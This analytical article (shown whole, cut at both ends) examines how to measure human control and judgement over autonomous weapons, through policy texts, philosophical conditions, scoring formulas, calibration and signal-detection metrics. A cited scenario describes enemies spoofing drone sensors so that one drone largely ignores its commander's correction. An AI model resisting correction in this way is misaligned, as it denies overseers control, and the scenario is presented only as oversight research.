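An inspector could check every item on the Senate list, which is an improvement. But the items are mostly equipment and records, and a supervisor who approved everything without reading it would have the same monitoring feed and stop button as a careful one. The draft's repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses is more promising for measurement. Vetoing a strike on an ambulance is a near miss, and if units reported such cases, analysts could begin to count the errors supervisors catch.

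Liang thought the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path to final passage. The House committee's version is sparer and leaves more to the Pentagon.

### Britain, NATO and the Geneva talks

British policy also relies on the word "appropriate". The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under this policy, that could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set in advance, so the invented mission might comply even without a supervisor. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. Neither document gives a test for deciding what is appropriate.

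Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. It sounds stricter, because a veto that nobody has time to use would hardly count as meaningful control. But people who agree on the phrase can still disagree about whether a human must consider each attack or only control the boundaries of the mission.

Diplomats have argued over such wording for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In September 2026 its group of governmental experts agreed on a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The organisation,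 which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the draft. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which were the terms closest to something an engineer or examiner could test. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility in areas including the exercise of human judgement.

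At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. They left open whether it would be legally binding, and the experts are to make recommendations on that too. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported negotiations. An agreed international standard therefore looks unlikely before late 2028, and it may not be legally binding.

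### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have said more than diplomats about what would make control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The paper proposes two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

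The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. An assessor can test this by changing a fact that ought to matter and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. In the invented mission, the assessor might replace a troop carrier with an ambulance on the same chassis, or send refugees across the area. Either the software or the supervisor should then stop the attack. Changes that ought not to matter, such as a different paint colour, should not affect the system's behaviour.

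In a harder case, the soldiers in an enemy armoured vehicle are waving a white flag that the software does not recognise and the supervisor cannot see. The invented tally would count an attack as correct, because the vehicle is what the commander asked for. But the commander has strong moral and legal reasons not to kill people who are surrendering, and the system has not responded to those reasons. A standard based on tracking therefore needs ground truth that covers more than whether the target is an enemy armoured vehicle.

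The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. To test a commander's understanding of the system, an assessor could ask before launch what it will do if it meets an ambulance built on a troop carrier's chassis, and compare the answer with what it does in simulation.

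Suppose an engineer knows that the target description matches those ambulances but considers what happens to them the army's responsibility. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission but doesn't know about the problem. Tracing fails because no one person both knows about the problem and accepts responsibility, even though the organisation as a whole does. A requirement to name a responsible person, like the one in H.R. 9729, would not reveal this failure, because the commander's name would be on the order.

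Neither condition has a threshold. Without vetoes, the hypothetical system attacks the wrong target one time in ten, and the theory does not determine whether that is adequate tracking. It also does not settle whose reasons count if the commander and the supervisor disagree. The theory's strength is its scope, because evaluators can use it to fault a mission in which the supervisor did everything possible but the target description, written months before, was flawed.

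### Four conditions for the person overseeing

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer instead. They wrote about high-risk AI in general, with the European Union's AI Act in mind, and not about weapons. They treat risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective only with enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that meeting the first three conditions amounts to being morally responsible for what happens.

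The supervisor in the invented mission has causal power if a veto reaches the system before it fires. A tester can measure how long a veto takes to arrive, with and without jamming. If it takes ten seconds and the system fires eight seconds after announcing an attack, the supervisor has no causal power, whatever the screen shows.

Access to the facts depends on what the supervisor can see and understand. A thermal image may show the shape of an ambulance but not the red cross painted on it. A tester could give experienced observers the same display with unlimited time. If they cannot tell the ambulance from a troop carrier either, the problem is the display, and training supervisors will not fix it.

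Self-control is the ability to act on one's own judgement. Exhaustion, panic or pressure from a superior can take it away. A tester might compare the same person's decisions when rested and after a night without sleep. Fitting intentions are the hardest to observe. One supervisor might want only to avoid blame and so veto anything doubtful, while another might want a high count of destroyed vehicles and veto nothing. Neither intends what the role requires, but their records could look normal on an easy mission. A tester could expose such intentions by varying what the unit rewards and checking whether the supervisor's vetoes change in response.

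Each condition is necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A rested, well-intentioned supervisor with an excellent picture of the situation cannot intervene if the radio link is dead. Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a correct decision either, since the supervisor could still mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank. Tests of performance, such as the share of wrong attacks caught, are therefore also needed.

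The tracking and tracing account fits the whole mission better, including the commander's direction, while the four conditions suit the supervisor. A force could use both, but it would still have to decide how much of each property is enough and what counts as a good decision once the conditions are in place.

### Judging by outcome or by process

The obvious way to judge a decision is by its outcome. The people in an ambulance care more about whether the supervisor let the system hit it than about whether the supervisor followed a sensible procedure. Outcomes are also hard to fake with paperwork.

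Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a single decision because they depend partly on luck. The invented mission has about two wrong attacks an hour. If a supervisor has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing both is one in four, and so is the chance of catching both. Two equally good supervisors could therefore get opposite results in the same hour.

The ground truth is also often missing. A force will usually know more about the vehicles it hit than about the ones it spared, because somebody may be able to photograph or visit a wreck, whereas a vehicle drives away after a veto. Its records may therefore show mistaken attacks but not mistaken vetoes.

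Knowing how a decision turned out distorts a reviewer's assessment of it, even when the records are perfect. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of decisions, many of them medical, with good or bad outcomes. People rated a decision as better when it turned out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. A review board that knows a strike hit an ambulance is likely to find warning signs in an image that looked ordinary at the time.

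The law of war judges a decision by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge, though not on others, because he could honestly have concluded from the situation as it appeared to him that the destruction was necessary. The Yugoslavia tribunal's Galić judgment (2003) set out a more objective test for disproportionate attacks, based on whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

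A lawful decision can end terribly. Suppose a supervisor sees a clear image of an enemy tank in an area where intelligence reports no friendly forces, and allows the attack. Friendly soldiers had captured the tank an hour earlier and told nobody. The supervisor still judged well, given the information available. A supervisor who is asleep when the system destroys a real enemy tank has exercised no judgement, even though the outcome is good.

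Assessors need to be careful about what counts as "available information", though. If they take the information on the screen as given, a force can lower the standard by showing its people less. According to NOTUS, early in the 2026 war with Iran the United States struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Bloomberg News puts the toll of the strike, in the city of Minab, at an estimated 120 children. An officer who saw only the label might have acted reasonably on it, but somebody had decided how often to check the data and what the officer would see.

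The main treaty rule on precautions, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, supports the same conclusion. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the rule is a useful model for assessment because it covers how people seek information as well as how they use what they already know. For the invented mission, an assessor would ask what the commander knew about civilian traffic, what another reconnaissance flight could have added, and whether there was time for one.

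Legality is also only a minimum. A commander could lawfully set a needlessly wide area for the invented mission, or choose a lawful strike that ruins a ceasefire negotiation. Experienced commanders may consider both decisions poor even if lawyers have no objection to either.

A process that assessors treat as a sign of good judgement can be easy to imitate. If assessors reward supervisors for looking at each image for 20 seconds, supervisors will learn to look for 20 seconds, whether or not they examine it carefully. Expert assessors may also disagree about what good practice is, or share a mistaken belief about it. Assessors should therefore check the process against outcomes over many trials. If supervisors who compare the image with a map catch no more wrong attacks than those who do not, assessors should give less credit for the comparison, even if experts consider it good practice.

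Reviewers should judge a supervisor's individual decision by the process used to make it, and that process by its results. This is fairly easy in a simulation, because the testers know what every vehicle is. For combat decisions, before reviewers learn what the vehicle was, they should write down what the supervisor could have known.

### When a total hides a failure

It is tempting to combine these considerations into one number, and two papers from 2026 propose formulas. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control over cyber weapons that states deploy. They rate five dimensions from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict the targets, whether it can override the weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and whether it can audit the results. Then they take a weighted sum:

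Score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

The pass mark is the total score of a system that only just meets the standard on every dimension. It depends on the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and on the required ratio of military advantage to harm. With a probability of 0.85 and a ratio of 15 to 1, such a system would score about 0.93 on override and 0.85 on the other dimensions, which gives a pass mark of 0.875.

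A system can reach that total without meeting the standard. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a system with perfect marks on four dimensions but 0.60 on override, where 0.93 is required. Its total is 0.88, so it passes. They therefore say that assessors must check each dimension as well as the total. Elsewhere they claim that their formula does not let a dimension be sacrificed for a higher total, but their example contradicts this.

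The weight on override is a design choice, so we vary it here to see the effect, keeping the scores on the other four dimensions at 1.

| Weight on override | Pass mark | Total if override is 0.60 | Total if override is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.858 | 0.96 (pass) | 0.90 (pass) |
| 0.15 | 0.863 | 0.94 (pass) | 0.85 (fail) |
| 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.88 (pass) | 0.70 (fail) |
| 0.35 | 0.879 | 0.86 (fail) | 0.65 (fail) |
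| 0.45 | 0.888 | 0.82 (fail) | 0.55 (fail) |

Each column shows a single system, and its rows differ only in the assessor's weights. At a weight of 0.10, a weapon that nobody can stop passes by a wide margin. Nayak and colleagues correctly found that the pass mark hardly moved when they varied the weight from 0.15 to 0.45. But the total for a system with uneven scores moves much more, and at a weight of about 0.31 its result switches between pass and fail.

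Their rubric gives 0.5 for override when the abort signal depends on a channel that may be unavailable. The invented mission relies on a vulnerable radio link, so it would score 0.5 as designed, and arguably 0 once the enemy starts jamming.

Sahoo's Control Quality Score, proposed in *The Controllability Trap* (2026), is the lowest of six measures, so it needs no weights. It is meant for military AI agents that interpret instructions and make plans. The measures cover whether the agent interprets orders as intended, whether corrections change its behaviour, how far its beliefs differ from the operator's, how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains, how recently it and the operator compared their information, and what share of a swarm still responds properly.

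In a worked scenario, an enemy feeds false sensor data to a group of eight surveillance drones. At minute 28 the six measures are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The score is the minimum, 0.58, so the drones may take only reversible actions. A plain average would be 0.78, which would require only closer monitoring. Doubling the weight on the first and last measures would raise the average to 0.82, and the mission would continue as normal even though one drone was largely ignoring its commander's correction.

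Taking the minimum is clearly safer here, but it still involves arbitrary choices. Each measure needs a scale, and changing the scale has much the same effect as changing a weight. At minute 28 the correction achieved 40% of its intended effect, which Sahoo converts to 0.67, implying a target of 60%. At other points, effects of 92% and 88% become 0.92 and 0.88, implying a target of 100%. If the target had been 100% throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level where the drones need explicit authorisation for every action. The minimum also depends only on the worst measure, so it would still have been 0.58 if the correction had worked perfectly.

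Nobody has shown that systems with high values on either score make fewer wrong attacks than systems with low ones. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative. When three separate instances of a language model applied their rubric, they agreed closely with one another but gave a failing score to the one hypothetical system that the paper had passed. Sahoo likewise says that his measures need empirical calibration. Until both scores are calibrated, a force would learn more from separate results, with a minimum for each, than from any total.

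The two formulas also mostly measure whether people could control the machine, rather than whether they judged well. Sahoo's third measure falls when the agent and the operator disagree, even if the agent is right. If both mistake a tractor for a tank, the measure still reaches its maximum.

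## Scoring the orders a commander gives the system

A commander's direction produces a written order that assessors can read, run in simulation and question the commander about without waiting for a mission. Several authors also think the most important judgement belongs in the order.

### Judgement before launch

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that late overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct a military algorithm's errors. In his example, soldiers have heard of a threat involving a white van, and any white van they see might carry explosives or a family. Santoro wants the balance between civilian deaths and missed threats set in advance, in line with doctrine, the rules of engagement and political accountability, because individual operators under time pressure will not set it consistently. After launch,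 he would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing single attacks.

Wesley and Poynton, in Small Wars Journal, support a similar view with a comparison from John Murray, a retired general who led Army Futures Command. Murray recalled that a soldier could qualify as a battle-ready tank gunner by correctly identifying 80% of vehicle flash cards as friend or foe, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The two tests may have differed in difficulty, and flash cards contain no smoke or decoys. But the figures weaken the assumption that a final human check always improves a decision.

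Santoro's argument works best when the supervisor has only the information available to the system, a condition he states. A supervisor who has just heard over the radio that a friendly platoon entered the area has information the software lacks, so a late veto could save lives.

One objection to relying on orders is that no commander can foresee every situation. Santoro replies that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under pressure is unlikely to handle it better. That is a reason to doubt the operator, but not a reason to expect an order written without knowledge of the situation to work. A person who doesn't understand what is happening can still choose to stop, whereas software will stop only if somebody has given it a rule for cases the order doesn't cover. Assessors can check whether the order includes such a rule.

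### From human control to human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "meaningful human control". They define control as a relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. In their view, such oversight limits the benefits of autonomy and depends on communications that an enemy can disrupt. They prefer mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves them to work out how. A machine would receive the same kind of order and act within the commander's intent.

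Hepworth and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Devitt with introducing the phrase "meaningful human command", but use it differently. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients set out their wishes for future medical care. Each directive defines the actions a system may take across a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine work out more for itself, which makes orders shorter but harder to check.

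Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through. They present this as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action that serves the commander's intent.

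Most readers would probably forgive the vehicle, but the invented mission is harder to judge. If the link fails and the system extends its search area by 7% to follow a retreating column, the commander might have approved, or the extra ground might contain a hospital. An order for a weapon therefore has to specify which limits the system may stretch, which it may not, and what happens if the link is down when the question arises. Hepworth and colleagues offer no way to score such an order. They name metrics as one of the most prominent technical challenges for their approach, and observe that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires and scales.

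### Target class, area and duration

The target class is the easiest part of an order to test. Assessors can run the target description against a library of labelled images and count how many enemy armoured vehicles and how many lookalikes it matches.

Suppose the commander's target description matches 90% of enemy armoured vehicles and 5% of tractors. In an area with 20 armoured vehicles and 40 tractors, the system would attack 18 armoured vehicles and two tractors, the same numbers as in the invented mission's hourly record. In farmland with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 tractors, a system with the same description would attack nine armoured vehicles and 10 tractors. The description therefore needs a separate score for each area where the commander plans to use it.

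An assessor can score the area by working out what each part of it contributes to the mission's value. Suppose a strip along a road accounts for two of the 18 correct attacks each hour and one of the two wrong ones. As in the earlier value-per-hour model, a correct attack adds V = 1 and a wrong one subtracts C. If C is 9, excluding the strip raises the mission's value from 0 to 7 units an hour. If C is 2, the value is 14 with or without the strip. The commander's score could be the difference in value between the boundary chosen and the best one anyone could have drawn with the information available at the time.

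Duration can be scored the same way. As the commander's information ages, the share of correct attacks might fall from 96% in the first quarter of an hour to 92%, 88% and 84% in the next three. The average is still 90%. With five attacks in each quarter and C at 9, the first half-hour gains 4 units and the second loses 4. The commander should have ordered a 30-minute mission or arranged new reconnaissance halfway through.

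### The confidence threshold

The value-per-hour model also gives a rule for setting the threshold. Let p now be the probability that one particular object is a correct target. Attacking it is worth p·V − (1 − p)·C on average, and leaving it alone is worth zero. Attacking is at least as good as leaving it alone when:

p·V ≥ (1 − p)·C

Adding p·C to both sides gives p·(V + C) ≥ C, so the system should engage only if:

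p ≥ C/(V + C)

When V is 1, the threshold is 0.67 if C is 2, 0.90 if C is 9 and 0.95 if C is 19. If an enemy tank left alone is likely to kill friendly soldiers, V should include the benefit of preventing those deaths, which lowers the threshold.

A good threshold can give value to a mission that would be worth nothing without one. Suppose that 15 of the 20 hourly attacks in the invented mission each have a 98% chance of being correct, and the other five each have a 66% chance. Together they produce the expected 18 correct attacks, and with C at 9 the mission is worth nothing. A threshold of 0.90 would remove the five less certain attacks, and the remaining 15 would be worth 12 units an hour.

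Assessors can also use the rule in reverse, since a threshold of t implies that C = V·t/(1 − t). A commander who sets the threshold at 0.80 is treating a wrong attack as four times as bad as a correct one is good. If the commander says in an interview that hitting an ambulance is at least 50 times as bad as destroying a tank is good, the order doesn't match the commander's own values. An assessor can find this mismatch without judging whether those values are right.

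Under the law of war, a commander may not deliberately attack civilians, however many tanks the same mission would destroy. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. It also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. None of these rules sets a percentage, and a result of 0.67 from the formula doesn't make an attack lawful. The legal limits should come first, and the formula should only make the threshold stricter. The formula is better suited to losses that a commander may legitimately weigh, such as wasting a munition on a decoy.

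### When the stated confidence is wrong

The threshold rule needs a true probability, but the software supplies only a score. The score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the objects rated 0.90 turn out to be correct targets. Many systems are not calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers they tested were often overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy.

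An overconfident system in the invented mission might have the following record, with V at 1 and C at 9.

| Stated confidence | Actual share correct | Average value per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.2 |

A commander who correctly works out a threshold of 0.90 and enters it will authorise many attacks that do more harm than good, because the right setting for this system is between 0.95 and 0.98. The commander applied the rule properly but misunderstood the system, so a fair assessment has to establish whether anyone had provided its calibration record. If the record was in the briefing and the commander ignored it, that counts against the order. If nobody had produced one, the fault lies mainly with the testers, although the commander could have asked for it.

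Checking calibration takes a lot of data at the high confidence levels that matter most. Out of 100 objects rated at 0.95, a calibrated system should get about five wrong, but by chance the number could easily range from one to ten. Test results also apply only to similar conditions. Snow, a new type of enemy vehicle or good decoys can make a calibrated system overconfident, so commanders should raise the threshold or shorten the mission when they expect conditions the test did not include.

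### Abort conditions

Assessors can score an abort condition by staging the triggering event in simulation and measuring whether the system stops, how long it takes, and how often it stops without good reason. A condition has no value if the system cannot detect the event. For example, "Abort if refugees enter the area" does nothing if the software cannot tell refugees from infantry. Assessors can test a cruder condition, such as "Abort if more than ten people on foot are within 200 metres of the target."

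False aborts are also a problem. If the system counts a swaying tree as a person on foot, it may end most missions early, and commanders will be tempted to drop the condition. Assessors should report missed aborts and false aborts separately, because stricter conditions usually reduce missed aborts but increase false ones.

### Replaying the same order

Assessors also need to test the whole order, because parts that work well separately can still combine badly. They can run it through many simulated variations of the mission, changing the weather, the civilian traffic, the enemy's tactics and when jamming begins. Before the first run, the commander lists what would violate the intent of the order, such as an attack on an ambulance or any attack after an abort condition. Assessors then count the violations and the enemy vehicles that escaped.

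If the invented order produces a violation in 30 of 1,000 variations, that figure reflects the machine as well as the commander. To separate the two, assessors can give the same system another commander's order and run it through the same variations. If the second order keeps the system off the road and produces 12 violations while destroying as many enemy vehicles, the difference comes from the second commander's better order. Even an order with no violations in 1,000 independent runs could have a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

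A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, and software may recognise a computer-drawn tank more or less easily than a real one. Commanders could also write orders to suit the test if they saw the variations in advance, so the assessors should keep them secret. People who wrote neither the order nor the software should add some of the surprises. The violation rate measures how the order performs against the surprises in the test, which may be more or less common in a real war.

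### Forecasting what the system will do

A commander who doesn't know how the system behaves can write a good order only by luck. To measure the understanding that the tracing condition requires, assessors can ask the commander how likely the system is to attack in each of several named situations. They then run the situations in simulation and calculate the commander's Brier score, a measure Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system attacked and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

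The commander of the invented mission might give these forecasts.

| Situation | Forecast that the system attacks | Did it attack? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy troop carrier in the open | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Ambulance on a troop carrier's chassis | 0.10 | Yes | 0.8100 |
| Tractor under a tarpaulin | 0.20 | No | 0.0400 |
| Tank half hidden by smoke | 0.60 | No | 0.3600 |
| Tank with people on foot beside it | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |

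The errors add up to 1.215, so the Brier score is 0.243. A commander who answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, which is almost the same. Two-thirds of the total error comes from the ambulance. If the commander had forecast 0.90 for it, the score would have been 0.083.

Commanders can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. A commander who believes that an attack has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so assessors should compare commanders only on the same set of questions, and should use many more than five questions. If the system behaves differently from run to run, they should repeat each situation several times.

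A good Brier score shows that the commander understands the system, but not that the commander will act on that understanding. A commander who correctly forecasts an attack on an ambulance and launches the mission anyway will get an excellent score for the forecast despite giving a terrible order.

### Ratings by experts

Some qualities of an order, such as whether the mission is worth its risks, are hard to simulate. Experienced officers and lawyers can rate these, as long as they don't know how the mission turned out. Hiding the commander's name and rank is also sensible. Each expert should rate the parts of the order separately before discussing them, so that one confident colleague cannot sway the group.

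The assessors should report how far the experts agree, but raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Suppose two experts each review the same 100 orders, each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each had accepted 80 at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa measures the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the experts achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is too low to justify decisions about a commander's career.

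Low agreement can mean that the instructions were vague or that some experts were careless. It can also mean that competent people want different things, in which case better instructions won't help.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, designed a programme around decisions on which trusted experts often disagree and no right answer exists. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), sought software that could make such decisions with no human in the loop, with medical triage as the test case.

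The method came from medical imaging. Radiologists may draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so evaluators check whether the software's line falls within the spread of the experts' lines over many trials. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a similar plan for decisions. Researchers would give trusted experts hard choices, infer the attributes behind their answers, and measure how closely the software matched. Triage professionals would then see decisions made by a person, by software aligned with those attributes, or by unaligned baseline software. Without knowing which was which, they would say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, rejected fixed risk values because the commander's intent changes between scenarios. For the same reason, a commander should choose C separately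 for each mission.

The attributes describe priorities more than skill. One is how far a medic favours patients who are not to blame for the situation. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for such experiments, gives the example of an injured thief with the more serious wounds. The baseline software treats the thief first because of the wounds, but someone who cares more about blame might not.

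Early results were weak. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) represented each person's answers as a probability distribution and compared it with the distribution of the software's choices. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, closer alignment between the two did not significantly predict trust. The researchers had asked roughly 12 questions per attribute, although their preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. In the next study, alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the priority given to saving the most lives, but not clearly for the other, the patients' later quality of life. When the team rescored the same data by a new method, alignment predicted trust for both. The rescored result is weaker evidence than a new trial would be, because trying a second method after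 a disappointing result gives researchers another chance to find a link by luck.

Later results look better. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, chose aligned software over baseline software 85% of the time when they had to pick one. The programme had raised its target for this preference from 60% to 85% for the second phase, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors.

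But the correlation between alignment and the participants' trust ratings was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Both results can be true, because a small difference may decide which of two options someone chooses even if other things have more influence on how much they trust either. DARPA (2023) gave the evaluation to CACI, which was not one of the companies building the software, but the evaluators presented these results jointly with researchers from the other contractors. British medics took part in a further trial in October 2025, and ParaData reports that they learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they reviewed was AI. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* described the analysis as still under way in April 2026.

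The most useful finding for assessing orders is that expert disagreement seems partly stable. McVay and colleagues report, without giving effect sizes, that participants' answers to the initial questions predicted how they behaved in virtual-reality triage, including whom they treated first. If that holds up, averaging the experts' views would hide real differences in values. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) still says that researchers "need to understand what to align to".

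Neither trust nor agreement with the experts shows that a decision is good. One attribute in the later study was how far medics favoured casualties from their own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine who receives treatment first. Software that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could therefore gain that medic's trust by making unlawful decisions.

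None of these studies applied the method to orders for weapons, but assessors could. They might ask 20 trusted commanders to write an order for the invented mission and find that their thresholds ran from 0.85 to 0.97. A new commander's threshold of 0.60 would then need an explanation. The 20 thresholds would look close together but imply very different values of C. With V at 1, a threshold of 0.85 implies a C of about 6 and one of 0.97 implies a C of about 32, so some commanders would be treating a wrong attack as more than five times as bad as others do. More training in how the system works would not settle that difference. A superior with authority over all of them would have to choose C, and assessors could then score each threshold against that choice.

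## Scoring the supervisor's decisions to allow or stop an attack

Even a well-written order leaves some wrong attacks for the supervisor to stop. Finding them among the correct ones is a detection task, like a radiologist's search for tumours among mostly healthy scans. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats AI oversight in general as a detection task. Assessors can therefore apply signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it.

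### Catch rate and false-veto rate

Suppose the supervisor makes these decisions over the ten invented missions.

| | Vetoed | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct attacks | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong attacks that the supervisor vetoes, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-veto rate is the share of its correct attacks that the supervisor vetoes, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Both rates are needed to judge the supervisor, because one who vetoed everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also block every correct attack.

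The vetoes leave 177 attacks, of which six are wrong, so the error rate among attacks carried out falls from 10% to 3.4%. People living in the area would care most about that figure, but it is a poor way to compare supervisors because it also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If the same supervisor worked with a system that was wrong 30% of the time, about 12% of the attacks carried out would be wrong, even with the same catch rate and false-veto rate.

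### Sensitivity and the criterion

After each announcement, the supervisor forms an impression of how suspicious the target looks. Wrong targets usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but the impressions overlap, because an ambulance seen from the side can look like a troop carrier and a tank under branches may not look like a tank. In the standard model, the impressions of correct targets form one bell curve, and those of wrong targets form another of the same width, centred at a higher level of suspicion. The supervisor vetoes any target that looks more suspicious than a set cut-off.

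Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-veto rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For this supervisor, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. A supervisor with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong attacks from correct ones. A supervisor with no leaning towards allowing or vetoing would veto 69% of the wrong attacks and 31% of the correct ones with a d′ of 1, and 93% and 7% with a d′ of 3.

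The criterion, c, describes that leaning:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-veto rate)]

The value of c is zero if the cut-off lies halfway between the two peaks. A positive value means the supervisor needs strong evidence before vetoing, and a negative value means weak evidence is enough. Here c is 0.56, so the supervisor is reluctant to veto. Some authors use the opposite sign. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, uses a negative c for a tendency to accept the advice, so comparing published values requires checking the sign convention first.

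The criterion can change while sensitivity stays the same. If the system hit an ambulance in one mission, the supervisor might veto more readily in the next. If d′ stayed at 2.2 but c fell to zero, the catch rate would rise from 70% to 86% and the false-veto rate from 5% to 14%. A commander who saw only the catch rate might conclude that the supervisor had become better at spotting mistakes.

A low d′ doesn't show whether the supervisor is at fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that the display may lack the relevant cues or the overseer may fail to notice them. Improving the software can also lower d′. If an update removes the obvious mistakes, such as tractors in open fields mistaken for targets, only the hard ones remain, and d′ may fall even though the supervisor's eyesight and judgement are as good as before. Assessors should therefore compare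 supervisors on the same set of announcements.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix adds half a veto to each count and one attack to each total, so 20 catches out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. The assumption that both curves have the same width may also be wrong, so assessors should always publish the two underlying rates with d′.

### Why an override rate measures nothing by itself

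The supervisor vetoed 23 of the 200 attacks, an override rate of 11.5%. Someone who vetoed 23 attacks at random would have the same override rate. On average, that person would stop 2.3 wrong attacks and 20.7 correct ones, so one in ten of the attacks carried out would still be wrong.

The table compares them with a machine with no supervisor and with a supervisor who has the same sensitivity but no bias toward allowing or stopping attacks. As before, V is the value of a correct attack, set at 1, and C is the penalty for a wrong one.

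| | No vetoes | Random vetoes | The supervisor | Same d′, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 21% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 11.5% | 70% | 86% |
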